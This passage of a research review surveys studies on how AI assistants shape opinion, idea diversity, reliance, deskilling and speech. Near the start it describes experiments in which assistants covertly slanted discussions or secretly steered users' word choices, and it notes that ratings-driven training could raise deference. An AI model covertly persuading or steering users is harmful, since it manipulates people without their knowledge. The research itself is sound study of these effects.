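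A smaller test by the same researchers more closely resembles an assistant with an unintended lean. Before the main experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which presented a favorable view of it to some and a balanced view to others. OpenAI's objectivity default is meant to prevent this sort of lean. After the discussions, the two groups' attitudes to social media differed by 0.168 standard deviations (0.095 to 0.240), and three weeks later the difference was still 0.101.

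Those two numbers give a first estimate of how fast such an effect fades. If it fades at a constant rate, about 84 percent remains after each week, and someone who had a conversation like this every week would eventually move about six times as far as after a single one. But the later measurement has a standard error of 0.040, so the share remaining after a week could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 100 percent, and the multiple could be two or more. Repetition might also bore people or make them suspicious. In the main experiment, users of the covert assistant were slightly more likely than the control group to find their assistant biased, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

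The effect on a population also depends on how many people raise a topic. If one user in twenty discusses social media with a slanted assistant, and each of their opinions shifts by 0.168 standard deviations, the average opinion among all users shifts by about 0.008 standard deviations. Political topics are rare. On the experimental platform, 0.04 percent of conversations concerned abortion, 0.3 percent immigration and 0.7 percent the war in Iran, while everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5 percent. The people who raise politics are probably the most engaged, and their minds tend to be the hardest to change. But an unintended lean could affect answers on a hundred subjects and shift opinions slightly on each.

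A slanted answer can matter more when people act on it immediately. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes a study in which customers were 32 percent more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original. The summaries framed the reviews more positively. This is evidence about people's immediate choices, and it does not show that their wider beliefs changed.

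### Do different assistants lean the same way?

A lean matters more if people cannot avoid it by switching assistants. In October 2026, Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo reported a possible example in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*. Status quo bias is a preference for whatever is already in place. In one pair of test questions, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1 percent, and the chatbot advises against it. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks about repealing it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

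The researchers wrote 24 such dilemmas, varied the size of the trade-off from 1 to 100 percent, and presented each version as both a new plan and an existing one. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports that this produced 28,800 answers from six chatbots. The chatbots recommended going ahead with 70 percent of existing plans but only 34 percent of new ones, according to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026). Differences between the chatbots accounted for just 6.2 percent of the variation. If their leans are really that highly correlated, more competitors would do little to cancel them out.

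The same lean toward current policy can push people in different countries in opposite directions. The assistant advises keeping the pause when a staffer's country already pauses its turbines, and advises against starting one when it doesn't. If both governments follow the advice, their policies remain different. Within each country, though, people on both sides of the debate get advice that favors current policy, which could narrow their disagreement.

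This study measured only model outputs, and advice about recipes and home heating showed no clear sign of the bias. People also have status quo bias, so an assistant would make things worse only if its bias were stronger than that of the advice it replaces. There is some evidence that it is stronger, at least on moral questions. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes an experiment in which models endorsed inaction more often than human participants did, even when action might have helped more people.

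On other questions, assistants differ a great deal. *Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, 2026) put 220 contested questions to six models. The study first forced each model to choose a side and treated that choice as the model's own position. In separate conversations, a user who leaned toward one side asked for help thinking the question through. On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra and two smaller models mostly followed the user's side, while Grok 4.6 tended to push its own position. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B, a third small model, reached no verdict in about 88 percent of their replies.

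All six models could argue either side at nearly full strength when asked, so the differences come from how their developers trained them, whether or not the developers intended that result. These differences in behavior affect how much people's opinions vary. A model that follows its users could strengthen the differences between political camps, like the imaginary assistant that reinforces local views. A model that pushes its own position would tilt both camps toward that position. One that reaches no verdict may do neither, although it can still influence people through the facts it selects.

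Users often cannot tell which they are getting. Of the replies to these requests that criticized the user's position one-sidedly, 85 percent presented no view as the model's own. Pradhan and colleagues used other language models to score the replies, and no users took part.

### Are assistants' answers less varied than a web search?

A research group led from Copenhagen tried to count how many different things language models tell people about a topic. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, tested 27 systems on 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop. They put each topic to every system in 200 different wordings, split the answers into about 70 million separate claims, and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. Then they calculated a measure that ecologists use for the variety of species:

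Effective number of claims = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group i. If a system makes four different claims equally often, the result is 4. If it makes one of them 85 percent of the time and each of the others 5 percent of the time, the result is 1.8, because most readers hear the same thing.

The most varied system, OpenAI's GPT-5, averaged 2,621 effective claims per topic. Up to 40 pages from a Google search averaged 3,110, or 18.7 percent more. The method probably understates the advantage of search, because it did not fully sample the rarer claims on web pages. The University of Copenhagen's announcement, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7 percent less varied than Google, but by those averages it is 15.7 percent less varied.

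Newer models gave more varied answers than older ones in every family the researchers tested except Qwen, with the largest increases in GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3. This rise doesn't fit forecasts that assistants will steadily narrow what people hear, though the newest system in the study dates from 2025. Systems gave more varied answers when they could draw on retrieved web pages than when they couldn't. Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorize more of their training text.

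The study shows that the web pages contained more variety than the models' answers, but it did not examine what users read or came to believe. Few people read 40 pages, and if almost everyone opens the same two or three results, Google users as a group may also see a narrow set of claims. More variety is not always better, since some claims are rare because they are false.

The sources of the claims matter for differences between countries. Wright and colleagues compared AI answers about topics from eight countries with Wikipedia. For five countries, the answers matched the English version significantly more than the local-language version, and for no country did they match the local-language version significantly more. The researchers asked their questions in English. Even so, people in different countries could come to share one account of an event in this way, while each of them sees a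 fairly varied answer.

Other tests also find little variety in model outputs. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, report that leading models often reduce a large set of valid answers to a few standard ones. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, describes a comparison of 22 chatbots with 102 people by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett. A single chatbot usually matched or slightly outperformed the average person on tests of verbal creativity, but the chatbots' answers resembled one another far more than the people's did. When the researchers increased the randomness in the chatbots' settings, the answers became nonsense.

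### Do people write more alike with an assistant?

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an early experiment in which some writers of short stories received ideas from a language model and others did not. Stories written with the model's ideas were rated more creative on average, mainly because the less creative writers improved, but they were also more similar to one another.

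In *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) pooled 61 results from 19 studies that compared people who worked with AI to people who worked without it. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an overall effect of d = 0.334, meaning that work done with AI was about a third of a standard deviation more alike. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random score from the AI group would exceed a random score from the other group about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if AI made no difference. The effect was statistically significant, and publication bias did not explain it.

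People converged most when they had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and less when they had to list as many uses as possible for an object such as a paperclip. A defined problem has fewer sensible answers, so people may rely more on the assistant's obvious suggestions. This would make planning documents and business proposals more prone to convergence than free brainstorming.

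Two further results concern long-term effects, but each rests on only a few studies. Outside the laboratory, essays and artworks became slightly less varied after AI tools became common. People also kept producing more similar ideas on new tasks after they had stopped using AI. If this effect lasts for months, an assistant could reduce variety even in work that people do without it, but the pooled studies don't show whether it lasts that long.

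These findings concern texts and designs, and they compare AI with no AI, while a developer has to choose between two versions of the same assistant. An assistant that asks for the user's idea before offering one might cause less convergence than one that immediately supplies a finished draft. A developer cannot tell from an average over 19 studies of different tools how much changing that default would reduce convergence.

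Whether texts have become less varied depends on what researchers count. Moon, Kushlev and colleagues propose in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening* that language models make wording more varied while the underlying ideas become more alike. They examined personal statements from 372,793 college applicants. If they are right, a program that compares only vocabulary could measure a rise in variety while admissions staff read about the same few experiences.

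### From similar texts to similar beliefs

Computer scientists and psychologists at the University of Southern California argue that chatbots are making people's speech, writing and thinking more uniform, and that this could reduce humanity's collective wisdom and ability to adapt. Their opinion paper, published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in March 2026 and described in Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, draws on the old idea that groups solve problems better when members think differently. The paper explains why convergence might matter and collects existing evidence that it is happening, but it does not include a new measurement of what people believe.

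In an experiment reported in *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, people discussed issues such as housing and immigration with an AI instructed to either strengthen or weaken their views. The conversations made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days and showed no sign of strengthening them. If this holds for ordinary use, an assistant that agrees with its users may do less to drive political camps apart than its answers would suggest. However, two people can both become less confident and still vote for opposite sides, so lower confidence doesn't necessarily mean more agreement.

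Researchers could measure the spread of beliefs directly by comparing the standard deviation of opinions between the two groups in a trial. For opinions that follow a bell curve, the number of people needed in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a proportional change c is

n ≈ 2.80²/c² = 7.84/c²

Detecting a 5 percent fall in the standard deviation of opinions would take about 3,100 people per group, and detecting a 1 percent fall would take 78,400. Detecting a shift of 0.01 standard deviations in the average takes 156,800, so spread is no harder to study than the average. A persuasion trial that records each person's opinion already has the data to measure spread. If it also recorded each person's region or party, researchers could separate the variance within regions or parties from the variance between them.

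Less variety may also go together with more novelty. Ghafouri (2025) argues that homogenization within specialized fields is only the first stage of a more complex process. One possible mechanism is that when specialists describe their work in a standard way, outsiders can more easily combine it with something else. The claim is theoretical but coherent, because people's ideas can be new compared with earlier ones even when they are similar to each other.

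Suppose ten city planners working without an assistant would each propose a different familiar traffic scheme. With an assistant's help, eight propose the same scheme, which no city has tried, and the other two propose two different familiar ones. The number of new proposals rises from zero to eight, while the effective number of different proposals, by the measure used in the Copenhagen study, falls from 10 to 1.9. If the new scheme works, the cities benefit from so many planners recommending it, but if it has a hidden flaw, eight cities may build it before anyone finds out.

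## Do people come to rely on assistants for their beliefs and reasoning?

If planners use an assistant to evaluate a new traffic scheme, their chance of finding a flaw depends partly on whether some of them can still evaluate a scheme without it. That ability could decline even while opinions stay varied, so researchers need to measure dependence separately from variety of opinion. They also need a standard for when dependence is a concern, because relying on a source one cannot check is often sensible.

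### Why dependence is often rational

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig defended relying on other people for one's beliefs. He gives examples of things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. Suppose A has evidence for a claim, and B has none but has good reason to think A has done the necessary inquiry. Hardwig argues that B then has good reason to believe the claim, even if B could not carry out the inquiry, judge its quality or follow the evidence. He adds that people who insisted on checking everything themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, because nobody lives long enough to examine it all.

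The argument requires that the chain of trust end with someone who has the evidence. B also needs some reason to think A is competent. A patient who doubts a cardiologist can ask other doctors, and Hardwig concedes that this only extends the patient's reliance on experts. But a second doctor may still catch the first one's mistake.

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, Google, 2026) applies this account to AI systems that gather and produce knowledge. Nobody can master every subject, so people will depend on these systems as they do on scientists and journalists, and they need grounds for trusting them. By this standard, a tenant who asks a reliable assistant about a deposit may be as rational as one who asks a lawyer. Dependence becomes dangerous when people lose the skill to manage without the assistant, stop noticing its mistakes, or have no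 independent source left to consult.

The loss of independent sources is easy to miss. Suppose an assistant answers yes-or-no questions about deposits wrongly 2 percent of the time, a tenants' advice office does so 5 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. A tenant who asks both will get the same wrong answer only 0.1 percent of the time. If the office starts taking its answers from the assistant, its error rate falls from 5 to 2 percent. But the two now always agree, so a tenant who asks both gets the same wrong answer 2 percent of the time, twenty times as often as before. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI already writes about 9 percent of US news articles in whole or in part, so readers who check an assistant's answer against the news may sometimes be consulting a similar system.

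### Belief offloading

People have long handed mental work to tools, for example by saving passwords on a computer. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, define a special case of it, in which someone uses an outside resource to form, maintain or revise a belief. A stored password is only information, whereas a belief guides what people do, and others can hold them responsible for it. The definition has three conditions:

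1. **Uptake.** The person adopts a claim because of what the assistant wrote, so that its framing or recommendation made a real difference.
2. **Formation.** The person reasons from the claim or acts on it.
3. **Integration.** The person's thinking and behavior stay in line with the claim later and in other situations.

Suppose a man asks an assistant to help him word a complaint to his girlfriend. If it only supplies the wording, he has handed over a task. But suppose it also remarks that her behavior was inconsiderate, and he comes to believe that she doesn't respect him. If that belief leads him to start an argument and shapes his later decisions about the relationship, he has offloaded a belief. Guingrich and colleagues also distinguish offloading from delegation, as when someone asks an assistant for the arguments on both sides of a policy and then makes up their own mind.

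The paper first requires all three conditions for belief offloading but later allows that the first two may be enough, with the third marking when the belief becomes stable. Researchers could detect offloading within days if two conditions are enough, but would have to follow people for months if all three are required. Hardwig's patient also seems to meet every condition, by accepting a diagnosis, taking the pills and believing the diagnosis for years. Guingrich and colleagues reply that an assistant generates or frames a claim instead of passing on a belief that someone else holds, but doctors do much the same when they make a diagnosis. Belief offloading is therefore better understood as a description of how someone came to hold a belief than as proof that something went wrong.

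People can rely on an assistant for their beliefs by asking for its judgment or by absorbing it without noticing. The eight-week experiment on covert argument about basic income tested only the second, and participants' views changed little. People who ask an assistant what to think may be more willing to accept its answer.

### Counting conversations in which users cede judgment

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest count of conversations in which users may be relying on an assistant for their beliefs or judgments. The researchers used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three kinds of conversation: those that could distort the user's beliefs about reality, those in which the user left moral judgments to Claude, and those in which the user left it decisions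 and actions that depend on personal values. In one recurring pattern, users repeatedly asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner and appeared to send its text almost word for word.

Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 76 of every 100,000 conversations. With moderate cases included, at least one of the three problems appeared in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5 percent of those on health or on society and culture, and less than 1 percent of those on software. Software made up about 40 percent of all use, so the overall average is a poor estimate of the rate for the personal questions on which people are most likely to defer.

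These figures measure the potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message that the assistant wrote. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 48 of every 100,000 conversations, signs of distorted actions in 18, and no signs of distorted value judgments. The true numbers are probably higher, since someone who regrets following advice has little reason to tell the assistant.

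Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm positively more often than average, so a developer who trains a model to earn good ratings could increase deference without meaning to. Among rated conversations, the share with such potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but a change in which users submit ratings could explain that rise.

A count of conversations cannot show how dependent any one person is, because a thousand users who each ask for one moral verdict produce the same total as one user who asks for a thousand. It also doesn't measure what users could still do alone, so a programmer who has forgotten how to find a bug without help would be counted in the safest category.

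### Taking the assistant away

Researchers measure lost skill with a withdrawal test. They give an assistant to one group and not to another, then remove it and set both groups the same task:

Withdrawal effect = average unaided score of former users − average unaided score of people who never had the assistant

A negative number suggests that using the assistant left people less able to do the task alone.

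The best-known example is a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). One group practiced math with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Compared with students who had no AI, this group's grades were 48 percent higher during practice but 17 percent lower once they lost access. The students apparently did not realize that they had learned less. The AI sessions covered about 15 percent of the curriculum in each of three grade levels, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

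Similar losses can appear within minutes. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomized experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. Each session lasted about 15 minutes. Part of each sample could consult GPT-5 while working on fractions or reading questions, until the assistant disappeared without warning for the last three questions. Participants could also skip any question:

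| Experiment | People analyzed | Correct without AI: former users | Correct: control group | Skipped: former users | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved version | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row exaggerates the effect. The researchers removed people who had solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying the AI's answers. This removed 43 people from the control group but only 6 from the AI group. The improved version used a test to select people before anyone had AI, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. In that version, the difference in skipping could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.24).

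Participants were paid the same however many questions they got right, so they lost no money by skipping. Some may have been able to solve a fraction problem but unwilling to try after losing a tool that did it for them. Liu and colleagues consider this loss of persistence serious in itself, since people learn difficult skills by struggling with them. But they tested people immediately, so the effect might be gone by the next morning.

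Other evidence covers longer periods but establishes causes less firmly. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It compared problems that AI can solve more and less easily, and supervised work with unsupervised work, and concluded that AI had reduced both the time students spent on math problems and what they learned from them. FutureEd's *From the Field* cautions that the study does not settle how much students use AI for schoolwork or how much learning they lose. An OECD review summarized in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) found the same broad pattern in several studies, in which people performed better with AI and then no better, or sometimes worse, when they lost it.

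These tests mostly concern school exercises. The position paper *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) describes a broader risk, that people who get used to finished answers may gradually lose the skill and motivation to weigh evidence. It argues that employers add to the problem when they reward staff for using AI as much as possible. Surveys link heavier AI use with weaker critical thinking, but this may be because people who dislike weighing evidence use assistants more. A withdrawal test could help here too. For example, after six months, researchers could ask former users and a control group to assess conflicting articles about a local tax without an assistant.

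### A trial in which students learned more

People who have used AI do not always do worse once it is taken away. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Some could use ordinary chatbots and others could not. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group, which averaged 56.3 percent. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they wrote better essays without help. Their assisted essays had been no more alike than the control group's, whereas most studies of homogenization found that assisted work was more alike.

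How students spent their time may explain much of the difference from the high school experiment. Both groups in the college study spent equally long on the assignment, but students with AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. Most AI users asked it to explain concepts. The 9 percent who mainly had it write for them submitted better essays in the first session, but their advantage was gone a week later. That subgroup probably contained only about seven people, too few to conclude much. The tasks also differed. Students can learn facts about gene editing from a good explanation, while skill in algebra comes mostly from practice.

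Results from workplaces are mixed too. Contractor and Reyes describe a study in which senior patent lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, while junior ones did not. In another study, programmers who had AI help while learning a new code library did much worse on a later test they took on their own.

### Months of use in medicine

The longest studies of what happens when AI is taken away from people who have used it involve doctors who search the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. The AI in these studies marks suspicious spots on a video screen. It does not converse or give opinions, so the results are only indirect evidence about assistants.

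In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced AI for colonoscopy, which the doctors then used in some examinations but not others. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 percent of patients during the three months before its introduction and in 22.4 percent during the three months after, a fall of 6 points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The comparison covers 1,443 examinations. The researchers did not randomly assign centers to introduce AI, and the later patients were somewhat younger. The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, though other changes at the centers might explain some of it.

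A Norwegian trial that ran from November 2021 to June 2025 found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 doctors work without AI, then with it, and then without it again, for a total of 5,013 examinations. These are the shares in which they found a growth of at least 5 millimeters:

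| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's final detection rate differed significantly from its first after adjustment for differences between patients. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The Polish doctors' loss may therefore be a temporary habit that fades once they stop using the tool. A simpler explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the AI, since their detection rate did not rise while they had it. The inexperienced doctors benefited from it, but they also gained more than a year of experience during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

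The two results may not conflict, since a fall of about 20 percent in the odds of finding a growth would fit both. In the Polish study, the odds after AI's introduction were 0.69 times their earlier level (interval 0.53 to 0.89). For experienced doctors in Norway, the figure was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12). In *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from reliance comes from single studies or weak designs and does not show how large or lasting the harm is.

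### When does a lost skill matter?

A withdrawal test measures how well people perform without the assistant, a situation that may seldom arise. Any skill they have lost matters only if the assistant may be unavailable or wrong. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars. The test would record a serious loss, although this person may reach port more reliably than before.

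Suppose an assistant raises performance by G when it is present, earlier reliance on it lowers performance by L when it is absent, and it is available for a fraction q of tasks. The average change is

qG − (1 − q)L, which is positive when q > L/(G + L)

With the high school results for GPT Base, G is 48 percent and L is 17 percent, so the break-even point is 17/65, or 26 percent. By this rough measure, students who will have the assistant for more than about a quarter of their later problems gain more than they lose. The 48 percent figure already reflects GPT-4's mistakes during practice. But the calculation treats every problem as equally important and ignores whether later skills depend on the one being practiced. Liu and colleagues note that students need fractions before they can learn algebra, so for a student who never practices fractions, the loss may be much larger than a fractions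 test would show.

The formula also ignores whether people lose the assistant at the same time. An accountant whose assistant fails can ask a colleague for help, but if the assistant fails for the whole profession and few accountants have kept the skill, few colleagues will be able to help. Tests that withdraw the assistant from individuals cannot measure this risk, because everyone else's expertise remains available.

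Researchers can test for unnoticed errors more directly by letting people keep the assistant, planting wrong answers in its output and counting how many they catch. Sánchez describes experiments in which doctors' accuracy in reading scans fell sharply when the AI was wrong, and a trial in which erroneous advice misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. To find out whether long use makes people worse at catching errors, researchers would also have to compare long-time users with new ones. *Brainrot* (2026) describes related evidence that people who learned new skills with generative AI were worse at recognizing its limitations and more confident in what it could do.

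### Answers, hints and checks

Developers can change some of these results through the assistant's behavior policy. The clearest comparison comes from the high school experiment, in which another group used GPT Tutor, which was instructed to give hints prepared by teachers instead of solutions. Practice grades rose by 127 percent compared with no AI, and Bastani and colleagues report that the later harm largely disappeared. In the formula, GPT Tutor had a larger G and an L near zero, so it did better than GPT Base whether or not students would have AI later. But the teachers' input may have mattered as much as the rule against solutions, and a general assistant does not have such input for every subject.

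The fractions experiment suggests the same. Of the participants with AI, 61 percent said they had mainly asked for answers, and this group solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group. The two groups of AI users had similar scores before the experiment, but they chose how to use the assistant, so the difference may reflect motivation. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a controlled experiment with logic puzzles in which people requested more help when each request cost them less, and those who requested help did worse after losing it. Making full answers even slightly harder to get might therefore keep people practicing to some extent.

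A developer can also keep full answers available and tell users what their use of help means for their learning. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Designing Against Deskilling* with 704 people who practiced fractions. Their assistant gave guidance by default and a complete answer only on request. Between exercises, some participants saw feedback on how much help they had requested and what this meant for their learning. The feedback multiplied the odds of requesting a full answer by 0.47 and the odds of success on a later unaided test by 1.51. For example, a 50 percent chance of requesting the answer would fall to about 32 percent, and a 50 percent chance of success would rise to about 60 percent. Another version offered 10 points for a correct answer with little or no help and 1 point after seeing the full solution, but the researchers found no evidence that these rewards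 changed either outcome.

Good help can raise skill as well as prevent its loss. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024), a study of 274 people, found no significant difference between what people learned from ChatGPT's math help and from help written by human tutors. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than people who had no help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better, though the study included only six doctors.

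Giving every user hints instead of answers is a poor default. Someone halving a recipe wants to know what half of three-quarters of a cup is, and a guiding question would be a nuisance. Hints can also be a problem for students. Maier and colleagues cite evidence that withholding answers can discourage weaker learners and make them more dependent, and that users get around such limits when an unrestricted assistant is available. ChatGPT and Gemini offer separate learning modes that rely on guiding questions. People who want a direct answer can leave these modes off, but the modes don't help students who never turn them on.

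For beliefs, rules about uncertainty and checking may matter more than hints. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 20 of them wrong, and the user has time to check 100. A user who chooses at random can expect to check 2 of the wrong answers. If the assistant marks 100 answers as doubtful, and those include 15 of the wrong ones, the user can check all 15 in the same time. If every answer carried the same warning, the user would have to choose at random again. Even accurate warnings help only if the user still has the skill to check or can consult a source that did not get its answer from the same assistant. None of the trials of hints, feedback or rewards varied how the assistant expressed uncertainty, so they do not show how large any benefit would be.

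Encouraging people to trust their own judgment can also go too far. In a randomized trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with access scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92 percent, so many of these physicians would have scored higher if they had relied on it more.

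## Do assistants change how people speak and argue with one another?

A discourse norm exists only if people share it, unlike a skill, which one person can lose while everyone else keeps it. People follow a norm because they expect others to follow it and to expect it of them. In many offices, for example, someone who misses a deadline apologizes to the colleagues who had to wait, knowing that they expect it and would think less of anyone who didn't.

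*Technohybridism*, a conceptual paper on language and AI (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026), distinguishes norms from regularities in how people use words. If half the country said "delve", that would be only a regularity. It would become a norm if listeners came to expect the word and thought less of speakers who didn't use it.

### Why a norm can hold for years and then change quickly

Mutual expectation keeps a norm stable, because anyone who abandons it alone pays a price. The price falls as others abandon it too, so a change can speed up once it has begun. Suppose that a share *a* of the staff in a large office let an assistant write their apologies, which are always long. The others switch from "sorry, my mistake" to long apologies once enough of the office has done so. What counts as enough varies from person to person along a bell curve, with an average of 40 percent of the office and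 a standard deviation of 15 points. Then

share next month = a + (1 − a) × F(share this month)

where F(x) is the fraction of the other staff for whom a share of x is enough. If *a* is 13 percent, the share who write long apologies creeps up to 31 percent over eleven months and then reaches 99 percent in the next four. If *a* is 11 percent, the share stops at 16 percent. Once nearly everyone writes long apologies, removing the assistant does not bring the short ones back, because each person's colleagues still write long ones.

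These numbers are invented, and real people watch their own team more closely than the whole office. But a survey in such an office would find only gradual change for most of a year before the old norm collapsed. To tell whether 11 or 13 percent was safe, a developer would need to know how much change each person has to see before joining in.

A few participants can similarly change how a real group behaves. *We need to focus more on the social effects of AI* (Christakis, 2023) describes an experiment in which 1,024 people in 64 groups could contribute to something that benefited their whole group. Over 60 percent did so at first. When the researchers added a few bots that contributed nothing, people gradually stopped cooperating, while cooperative bots made people kinder. The experiment measured how people behaved, but the groups had only about 16 members, who believed that the bots were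 human, whereas people who use ChatGPT know that it isn't.

### Do people talk like ChatGPT?

Researchers who want to know whether people have adopted assistants' vocabulary study unscripted speech, because a word like "delve" in an email may have been pasted from an assistant. The largest study is *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), by Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, who have since extended their data to April 2026. From 1.4 million English podcast episodes, they used software to select the 824,634 that contained spontaneous conversation, a total of 737,083 hours.

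To find the words ChatGPT favors, Yakura and colleagues had OpenAI's models polish texts written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and counted which words became more common. "Delve" came at or near the top. They then compared each favored word with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT neither favors nor avoids and whose combined frequency had matched the favored word's trend before the release. They excluded close synonyms because ChatGPT may have changed how often people use those too.

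The table gives the share of episodes containing "delve", relative to its synthetic control:

| Podcast category | 13 to 18 months after release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |

The early rise in "delve" was clearest in science and technology podcasts (95 percent confidence interval 22 to 63 percent). In sports podcasts, the word became slightly less common. Of the 36 words most typical of ChatGPT, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, 13 of them by a statistically clear margin. Eight became less common, two of them clearly. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have remained more common than their controls.

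These words were probably not already coming into fashion before ChatGPT's release. Yakura and colleagues tested this by treating each of 28 earlier months as the release date, and found no rise on average after those dates. But speakers may have picked up the words from colleagues, or from articles that someone else had written with an assistant, rather than directly from ChatGPT.

A separate experiment shows that people can directly imitate a chatbot's word choices. 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that had been secretly instructed to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent of the time, and only 15 people had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. The effect was about as large as in conversations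 between people, so a word that someone picks up from an assistant could then spread from person to person. But the test came minutes after the game and used words that everyone already knew.

The later decline of "delve" also has two possible explanations. Speakers may have begun to avoid the word because it had become notorious as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI's newer models also stopped favoring it, so people encountered it less. The podcast data can't separate these causes. If speakers were avoiding the word, its decline is better evidence of a norm than its rise was, because they would have dropped it for fear of what listeners might think of them.

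*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) instead compared 34 AI-associated words with their synonyms in conversational podcasts. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gives the size of the podcast sample as 22 million words and reports the same convergence. Comparing words with their synonyms can exaggerate the change, because when people replace "explore" with "delve", "explore" also becomes rarer. Yakura and colleagues' method avoids that problem, so its agreement with the podcast study makes the finding more credible.

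ChatGPT came to prefer the word "delve" without a written rule requiring it. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* links such preferences to training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's replies.

Evidence from writing is broader but harder to interpret, because an assistant may have written the text. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compared news from 2020–2021 with news from 2023–2024. AI-associated words became 15.1 percent more common on average, while matched comparison words became 4.5 percent less common. In eight languages, the AI-associated words declined. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) finds that the shift in scientific papers affects slightly over a thousand of the tens of millions of distinct words. Plain words such as "good" and "happen" have declined in those papers, but Yakura and colleagues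 found no similar decline in speech for words that ChatGPT avoids.

The podcast studies are the best evidence here of a change across a population because they record what people said on a large scale. But those people are English-speaking podcast hosts and their guests, who may follow AI more closely than most people. The change is also superficial, since a host who says "meticulous" instead of "careful" may argue, interrupt and concede as before.

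### The customer-service reports

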